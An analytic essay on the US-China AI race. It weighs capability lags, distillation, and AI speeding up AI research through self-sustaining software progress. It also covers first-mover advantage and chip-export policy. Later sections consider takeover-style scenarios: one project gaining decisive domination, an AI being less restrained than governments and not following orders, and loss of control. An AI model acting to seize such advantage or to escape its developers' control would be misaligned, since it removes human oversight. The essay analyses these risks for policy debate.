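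Timing explains some of this. The 3% figure predates Fable 5.2, which scored above the trend for reasoning models. A lag also grows by a month for each month the follower releases nothing better. K3's preliminary ECI score was about level with the frontier of February 2026. If no Chinese company had improved on it, the lag would have grown from five months in July to nine by the release of Fable 5.2. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both released newer models, so the actual lag is probably shorter.

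For general ability, a lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence. Amodei's May estimate of six to 12 months for the most dangerous cyber skills still looks reasonable. The lag has persisted for three years even though rivals copy constantly, which fits Gan's model, where a lead settles at about eight months. Because such a lead lasts only while the leader keeps advancing, an actor that values it has a reason to keep racing but never reaches a point at which it has won.

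### Models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate so far compares models that outsiders can test. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic launched it in April through a restricted program and released Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, in June. If the February version was as good as the April one, Anthropic reached that level about three and a half months before any public model did.

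Chinese companies hold models back too, so the correction depends on the difference:

true lead = public lag + time the leader holds its model − time the follower holds its model

K3's public lag was 5.3 months, but the true lead was almost eight months if Anthropic held a comparable model for 3.5 months before releasing it and Moonshot held K3 for one. The one month is a guess, though scaling01 also thinks that American companies test for safety longer than Chinese ones do. When a leader delays a release, public leaderboards show convergence even if the real gap hasn't changed. Scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly for this reason and expected the impression to fade once OpenAI released GPT-6 and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. K3's fall to ninth place fits that prediction.

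Scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview. This lag runs forward from the leader's launch, while the other estimates look back to when the leader was at the follower's level. Extending the Chinese trend gives March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's April launch, and extending Moonshot's and Z.ai's individual trends gives late December 2026. Both forward-looking lags are longer than K3's backward-looking lag, mostly because the American frontier has been rising faster.

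Internal models matter most for the strongest versions of the race argument. If AI speeds up AI research, a company benefits from its best internal model, and that model would also determine whether the company is the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Lags between public models are a better guide to commercial competition, because customers can buy only what companies release.

### How capabilities reach rivals

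**Published methods.** OpenAI and DeepMind published the scaling laws, so any developer could copy the methods. Leaders could slow followers somewhat by no longer publishing. But rivals can still learn from a released model that a method works, and Cloutier and colleagues describe laboratories reverse-engineering each new advance from the outside. Leaders could withhold that evidence only by keeping the model itself private.

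**Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone else can catch up with that model in the time it takes to download them. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that, without human help, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. It could not do the same to Chrome. The leading American companies already keep their best weights private. OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025 scored 141 on the ECI, nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. If American companies published no weights, the leading open-weight models would still come from China.

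Distillation usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a milder form, the stronger model only grades the weaker one's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation of American models, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable. A Chinese reply, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted technique in the industry. Neither side says how many months distillation saves.

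The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results are a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn coding and general knowledge but few exploits. This is plausible, but a hacking filter wouldn't explain why K3 was also weak at FrontierMath. CAISI also found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, although Z.ai may have trained it differently. A compute shortage could explain K3's weakness in both mathematics and hacking.

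Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing of AI companies' progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Scaling01 calls this a weak test, because catching up may be easier than leading and because the analysis covers the two Chinese companies that improved fastest. A leader could end most distillation by no longer selling access to its best model.

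**Staff moves.** Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and scaling01 finds the two companies on almost the same trajectory. Cloutier and colleagues mention that researchers left Meta's laboratory for the French company Mistral. These cases show that employees take know-how with them, so they would still carry it to rivals if a leader stopped publishing. None of the lag estimates separates the effect of staff moves from other causes of catching up. Staff moves may matter less between countries, since Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already have world-class talent and mainly lack compute.

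A rival that stole a model's weights would catch up to that model immediately. Chinese companies' public models have steadily lagged by several months, so they are unlikely to be stolen copies, but the lag isn't evidence about what a government might use in secret. A leader that released less could still have its weights stolen, and would give thieves more reason to try. Chip smuggling is better documented than weight theft. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that Chinese developers also rent advanced hardware abroad.

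Even if leaders shared nothing, followers would eventually match their past performance, because each level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. Stewart cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Much of this decline comes from better chips, so a leader can't slow it by keeping its research secret.

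We can roughly estimate how much the other channels contribute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the largest training runs differed by the same factor of seven, and both countries had equally good methods and increased their effective compute twelvefold each year, the American lead would be nine or ten months. Most measured lags are shorter, as we would expect if some of the leader's work reaches its rivals. But American compute is also divided among more competing companies and more customers, which may explain part of the difference.

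A leader that kept its best models to itself would therefore stop most distillation and delay the copying of its methods. But staff would still move to rivals, theft would continue, and chips would keep getting cheaper.

### Having a capability and using it

A country can catch up in capability without using AI much, or use AI widely while its own models trail. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, says the leading American laboratories are betting that computing power will produce transformative abilities. China has organized around open models and rapid deployment across its economy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's "AI Plus" program to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government, while the country's best models still trail by several months or more.

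Models can take longer to become useful than one laboratory takes to catch up with another. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, although it had seemed to match OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, they considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Chinese models thus took about a year and a half after R1 to become economically useful.

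Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, CAISI reports, while OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion. Customers were paying OpenAI nearly 200 times as much, although the two companies' models were months apart in capability. Revenue understates how much people use Z.ai's models, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

Token counts have the opposite weakness. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the month to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens, China Daily reports. But the model is cheap, so its users may use many tokens on work of little value. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes about 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

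China also faces obstacles to using AI that don't show up in benchmark scores. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that different Chinese AI chips often need different software, so developers spend extra time adapting models to each type. In Sytsma's terms, China may be closing the technology gap faster than the deployment gap, at least where deployment depends on domestic chips.

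## Does being first bring a lasting advantage?

American AI companies lead Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months in general ability, and the gaps among the American companies are smaller. Racing for such a lead makes sense only if the leader can do something valuable with those months. Any benefit that depends on being ahead fades as rivals catch up, but a benefit won by reaching a certain capability first may outlast the lead.

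| What a leader could do with a few months | Kind of reward | How strong the case is |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own AI research | Gap value, or a threshold prize if the speed-up sustains itself | Good evidence of a speed-up, little evidence that it sustains itself |
| Find software flaws first | Gap value | Strong, but the advantage is brief |
| Break codes first | Threshold prize, while the break stays secret | Plausible |
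| Sell better models | Gap value | Strong, with little sign that it lasts |
| Dominate its rivals | Threshold prize | Weak, though the prize would be by far the largest |

### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR each published a measure of AI's contribution to AI research in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

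The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so it can rise because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks suit agents. It can also understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work. In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), the earlier edition from September, an AI classifier judged success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did little high-level planning, and OpenAI expects the tasks that resist automation to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

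Anthropic estimates how much of its AI development work Claude leads, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish such figures regularly. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervised. By this measure, it led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work entirely on its own.

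The 26% is a share of the work, not a speed-up. If that share took researchers no time and nothing else changed, they would do 1.35 times as much work (1 divided by 0.74). The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. But Anthropic's own model did the grading.

To measure how fast the resulting models improved, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as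 fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Leaving out internal models may explain why the public ECI rose at a steady 15 points or so a year until June.

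Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. If so, the company believes rivals could copy part of what made it faster.

Anthropic's public statements also gave rivals only an imprecise idea of its speed. In August it said that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

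### Why doubling the pace takes far more than twice the work

AI progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. In Ord's figures, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms add another threefold, so algorithmic progress would have to run about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times.

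She then assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter equally. In her simple formula, output is the square root of the product of labor and compute, so with compute unchanged, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also run out faster when researchers work faster, so she guesses that AI now multiplies the labor of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff told the company informally that they gained about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, and she calls her figure very uncertain.

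A speed-up of this kind gives the leader an advantage only while its rivals' research is slower. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace and multiplies a rival's by 1.4. After a year, the leader has made 0.6 years more progress than the rival, measured at the old pace. That is about nine points on the ECI, slightly more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. If the rival's pace also doubles, the lag in months stays the same, although each month represents twice as much progress.

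How much slower the rival is depends on how far behind it is and which models it can rent. On Anthropic's index, AI-led work rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August, so a rival six months behind on the same path would still have had almost none. But Anthropic sells access to its models, and a rival that could use them for research would share the benefit, so the leader's advantage comes mostly from models it keeps for itself.

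### When progress would sustain itself

Feedback into research becomes a threshold prize if it can continue without more chips or people. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines this condition for AI systems that can do all the research needed to improve AI software, running on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

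Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If r is greater than one, progress sustains itself because research output grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. If r is less than one, AI still speeds up research, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before.

The reason is simple arithmetic. To double the software's efficiency, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Meanwhile, the doubling of efficiency has doubled the amount of research that AI does each month. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

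2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling takes 21% less time than the last if r is 1.5, and 35% more if r is 0.7.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months, the leader starts six months before its rival, and nobody copies anyone:

| r | Leader's advantage in software when the rival starts | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.5 | 4.9-fold | 38-fold |

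The lag is six months in every case, but how the capability gap changes depends entirely on r. Two people can therefore agree that the leader is six months ahead and disagree about whether that matters. The growth in the last row can't continue for long, because with an r of 1.5 the formula gives infinite progress after about 14 and a half months. At some point software would approach its limits and r would fall.

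Eth and Davidson conclude from past gains in algorithms that r could well be above one, but estimates vary widely because nobody has a good record of the research effort behind those gains. They also discuss the objection that experiments need compute. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips raises effective research effort only about 1.4-fold, and r would have to be above two instead of one. OpenAI also says compute limits progress and may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

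METR's finding doesn't settle the value of r, because research also accelerates while AI takes over a growing share of it, even if r is below one. That acceleration would fade once little remained to automate. Mowshowitz emphasizes that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

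Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require a high r, and a low r would prevent it. There is now good evidence of a speed-up, and a company with a few months' lead can use the speed-up to widen the gap. The evidence that the gap would keep widening without more chips is much weaker.

### Software flaws and broken codes

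If a company can find software flaws before anyone else, it can use them for attack or defense. An attacker can exploit a flaw only until somebody fixes it, so the advantage shrinks as rivals build similar tools and defenders repair their systems. Some gains last longer, because the attacker keeps any stolen documents and can leave hidden ways back in. A few months of easy access to a rival's networks could therefore be very valuable to a government, although it would have to find new flaws as the old ones were fixed.

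Defenders can use the same months to fix software before attackers have comparable models. They have to move quickly, because a published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks. If the leader fixes widely used software, its rivals become safer too. A lead in finding flaws is therefore useful, but most of its benefit is gap value. Rivals probably lag further behind in the most dangerous hacking skills than in ordinary ability, which makes the benefit somewhat larger.

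Codebreaking is different because a single discovery can make many messages readable at once, including encrypted traffic recorded years earlier. Whoever makes the discovery first also has a strong reason to keep it secret, since other people would otherwise change their codes. In the Second World War, the Allies read German messages encrypted on the Enigma machine and kept this secret until the 1970s. Their advantage lasted for years because Germany continued to trust the machine.

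Discoveries in late 2026 made this route more than hypothetical. On November 30, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. They included a new attack, which would need a quantum computer to run. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack did not break the American standards, but expected it to improve. The news site The Record reported in December that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer codes, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

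Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings. Since both companies had such findings, the leader in this field may not be alone for long. A second discoverer can't undo what the first has already read, but it can warn everyone to change codes. Being first therefore brings a threshold prize that lasts as long as the secret does. The prize goes to governments more than to companies, which can't lawfully read other people's messages and have little to gain by trying. Reading a rival's secrets would give a government a large intelligence advantage, but would fall well short of giving it power over the rival.

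### Customers reward the best model, then move on

Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 article *First-Mover Advantages* is the standard account of why being first might benefit a business. They identify three sources of advantage. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, take scarce resources before anyone else, and gain customers who find it costly to switch. They also list disadvantages. Followers can copy the pioneer's work cheaply and wait until it is clear what customers want, and the pioneer may be slow to respond when technology changes.

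OpenAI pioneered chatbots with ChatGPT in November 2022, but its early lead with customers did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it in revenue. In figures that Willison (2026), a software blogger, collected from an August Financial Times article, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

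Revenue responds quickly to a better model. OpenAI's rose 35% between the start of July and the second half of August, after a slow start to the year, and the Financial Times credited the launch of GPT-5.6. At its usual growth rate, OpenAI would have gained about 20% over that period. The remaining increase is worth about $4.5 billion a year, or nearly $400 million a month. That would cover the cost of training a $1 billion model in under three months, but a $10 billion model would take more than two years, far longer than any recent lead has lasted. This comparison favors racing, because it leaves out the cost of the computers that serve the new customers.

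These figures don't distinguish customers who left a rival from customers who were new to AI. But revenue that a leader gains within weeks of a launch may move to a rival just as quickly after the next one. The Financial Times headline also described Anthropic's best model as struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users.

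Of the advantages on Lieberman and Montgomery's list, securing scarce resources first probably matters most in AI. Todd notes that revenue pays for compute, which helps produce the next model. A company that led for a year could use its income to reserve chips and electricity that its rivals would lack, an advantage that would outlast its lead. Switching costs may grow too. Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. A business that has built its software around one company's agents can't replace them as easily as it could replace a chatbot.

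In other industries too, being first has often brought no lasting advantage. Golder and Tellis, in a 1993 study of about 50 product categories, found that 47% of pioneers failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10%. Earlier studies had found better results for pioneers, partly because they surveyed only surviving firms. Early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. AI companies may differ because they need so much money, but the ordinary commercial case for racing depends on gap value, so the investment has to pay off quickly.

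### Two lessons from history

The United States had a much clearer lead in nuclear weapons than any country has in AI. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. During those four years, the United States alone had a weapon that could destroy a city, and it used two against Japan in the first month.

The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into control over the Soviet Union. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, and Moscow refused. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly did not give the United States control partly because it had too few bombs to stop the Soviet army from advancing through Europe, with nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. American leaders were also unwilling to start a war against a recent ally, and they expected the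 monopoly to last longer than it did. In September 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one. Spies had helped Soviet scientists copy the American design.

A temporary lead therefore brings a lasting advantage only if the leader also has many weapons, the will to use them and some idea of how long the lead will last. AI software could spread to millions of machines faster than factories could make bombs, which weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. But if an AI designed a decisive weapon, someone would still need time to build it.

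Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, throughout their economies, and that who invents them matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools across many industries, helped by its large supply of trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, but it didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

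If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in building models makes little difference to national power, because adoption takes decades. The country with the right skills and institutions would gain the most, even if it didn't build the models first. Ding has few case studies, though, and countries' size and resources also affected the results. The strongest objection to his argument is that AI might speed up its own adoption. AI agents could do some of the work of reorganizing a business around AI, which electric motors couldn't do for factories. So far, however, the evidence from business fits slow adoption better than fast adoption. Ding's argument weakens the case for racing toward the next model but leaves a strong case for competing over adoption.

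### Could a short lead bring domination?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the take-off from human-level AI to superintelligence. He found that in past races for technologies such as atomic bombs and satellites, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. If the take-off lasted days or weeks, one project would probably finish before its rivals had begun. If it lasted decades, several would advance together. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

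He also asked why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, and suggested that an AI might be less restrained than a government because it might have fewer doubts and less internal disagreement. But this advantage would belong to the AI, and its developer would share in it only if the AI followed orders.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could become dominant even if the take-off started slowly. When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in technology. If AI made all technology advance ten times as fast, a project six months ahead would have the equivalent of a five-year lead today. Rivals could fall too far behind to catch up even if progress were smooth, with no sudden jump.

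The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the lag stays at six months while everything else speeds up. AI may also speed up copying, by helping engineers reproduce a rival's method or break into its computers. If copying also became ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to a few weeks and the technology gap would be no larger than before. Experience since 2023 offers some support to both sides. Open-weight developers have matched the first model of each new era faster than in the era before, but they still lag behind the frontier. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the leader keeps its best models to itself, as companies increasingly do.

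In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They cite the size of the lead required, the ease of theft and the risk of nuclear instability. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose everything might attack before the leader was ready. The leader would have to disable the other country's submarines and missiles almost at once, and a partial success would leave enough weapons to destroy the leader's cities. They also think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits of AGI with much less risk.

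Their argument about the size of the lead is weaker if progress sustains itself. With an r of 1.5, a six-month lead became a 38-fold advantage in software within a year of the leader's start, so an ordinary lead could grow into a very large one. The argument about nuclear weapons holds up better because it depends on the physical world, where a leader with software 38 times as efficient would still have to find every submarine.

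Domination therefore needs three things to happen together. AI research has to become self-sustaining, rivals have to fail to copy or steal the results, and the leader has to turn its software into usable force before a nuclear-armed rival reacts. If each had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Even then, domination would be a reason to race only if racing made the difference. This is too weak a case to treat domination as the expected reward for leading, though a prize this large can still affect the decision at low odds. Anyone who counts a small chance of domination in favor of racing also has to count a small added chance of catastrophe against it. Losing control would be most dangerous under the same conditions that would make domination possible, which are very fast progress and AI powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state.

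## Which policies fit which beliefs?

People cite the AI race to defend opposing policies, such as keeping chips from China or selling them there, and guarding model weights or publishing them. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for a slower pace, although they are racing one another. Each policy makes sense under some beliefs about progress, diffusion and the value of being first.

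| Policy | Beliefs that support it | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Compute still limits the follower, who can't get enough chips elsewhere | Followers can keep up by copying, or with their own chips |
| Lighter regulation, faster data-center building | Rules and compute shortages cost months that matter | A short lead is worth little, or haste causes costly accidents |
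| Keeping weights secret | Rivals couldn't soon build an equal model themselves | Rivals catch up mostly through their own work |
| Releasing open weights | Wide use is worth more than a capability gap | The gap is valuable, or misuse is a grave danger |
| Promoting adoption | Users stay, or learning to use AI takes years | Whoever has the best model wins a threshold prize |
| Defense and resilience | Dangerous capabilities will spread soon, and defenders can prepare in time | Attackers keep the advantage however long defenders have |
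| Coordinated slowdown | Extra time reduces a shared danger, and rivals would slow too or couldn't overtake | A rival would overtake, or the time wouldn't make AI safer |

### Chip controls and Chinese progress

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led many people to conclude that the restrictions weren't working. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may even be speeding China up, because engineers who are short of compute learn to use it more efficiently. It also argues that American companies lose sales.

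In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects, but he called export controls more important than ever. He used a simplified scaling curve on which a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any given score. If both developers keep spending as before, they reach about 46% and 66%. The larger one is still 20 points ahead, so the shared efficiency gain doesn't weaken its advantage in chips, even though the smaller one can now reach 40% for $5 million.

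DeepSeek also had more chips than people assumed. It reportedly had 50,000, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as in Ord's estimates, a gap of that size equals only three to five months of growth.

Amodei expected the controls to matter most later. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI at first, and they might use it to build better AI and make their temporary lead last.

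"Rivals have caught up" and "controls are vital" can both be true if the first refers to models that a follower has enough compute to train and the second to models that it doesn't. The case for controls depends on compute limiting the follower and on the resulting lead being valuable. The second condition is harder to establish because the evidence that AI progress can sustain itself is still weak.

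Anthropic has since repeated the argument. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cited an analysis estimating that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited executives at Chinese laboratories who say compute is their main constraint. These executives may know best what limits their laboratories, but they would also benefit if Washington eased its restrictions.

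After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the American lead as shrinking by the month, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that it had seemingly gone from months to weeks. Broader tests showed a lag of roughly four to eight months, but even that fits poorly with what Amodei expected in 2025. He estimated then that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and he expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly. Almost two years later, several Chinese companies still build them, and the lag has not grown.

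Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation, and the loopholes were real. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global chip sales but didn't do so until November 16, 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. The new rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It also gives overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license.

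This explanation could excuse any result, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models lag and blame loopholes if they don't. They should therefore say in advance what would change their minds, and the new rule offers a test. If it cuts Chinese companies off from foreign data centers and their models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, compute probably isn't what limits them. A widening lag would support Amodei. The test is imperfect, because the companies keep the chips they already have, and the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba, an online retailer, also develops leading models. A Chinese model that matched the frontier on unseen tests with a verified tenth of the compute and no distillation would be stronger evidence against the controls.

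Even export controls without loopholes might achieve less than Anthropic hopes. It cites a study in which stricter rules give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With equally good methods and twelvefold annual growth, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of just under 12 months, about the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic wants. A 24-month lead would require a 144-fold advantage. Reaching the upper part of the range would therefore require Chinese companies to fall behind in methods too, which is why the measures against distillation matter so much to Anthropic's plan.

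Controls could still matter if Chinese and American models were equally good. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months. With equal models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5).

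Someone who believes returns to compute are flattening has less reason to want export controls, as Kevin Xu argued in Interconnected in 2024. He also thought that a shift toward models that use more compute while answering would favor China, because the most powerful training chips would matter less. Amodei wanted to extend the ban to the H20, a chip that is weaker for training but good at running models. If compute matters most for running models, controls can remain useful even when returns to training compute flatten, provided they cover different chips.

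People also disagree about how export controls affect American industry. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two camps. One assumes that American technology will always be the best, so keeping it at home has little downside. The other fears that strict controls encourage competitors that may end up ahead, and would "flood the zone" with American exports. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the controls. That shows China would have tried to build its own chips anyway, but not that those chips would have had as many customers without the controls.

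### Lighter regulation and more data centers

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times. His concern about a moratorium makes sense if the US lead is short and China would keep developing AI. The case for self-regulation also depends on safety rules causing enough delay to matter.

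Amodei, who also wants to stay ahead of China, rejects that premise. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft in June 2026 to justify Anthropic's plan to let the government block unsafe models. Parrack adds that accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A rule that prevented such setbacks might not slow a company down, though nobody has measured this.

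Faster data-center building fits more beliefs, because data centers serve customers as well as train models. Sacks, who blamed bans on new data centers for American losses, could defend building more of them even if every leading model were equally good. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) is skeptical of the alarm because, by available counts, the United States already has more than ten times as many data centers as China. Those counts leave out the data centers' size and chips, so they are weaker evidence than Parrack's nine-to-one figure for compute. For someone who believes training returns are flattening, the case for building depends on demand from users.

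### Secret weights and open weights

Amodei's June essay also calls for strong security standards to protect model weights. Parrack goes further and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by theft or distillation. These beliefs support secrecy if diffusion is fast because rivals copy. But if Chinese companies would build an equal model in six months anyway, fast diffusion is an argument against secrecy, because secrecy would protect only six months of advantage.

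Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that the heads of American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw those models as a serious competitive threat. He may be right about their motive, but a company can profit from a policy that is also good for security.

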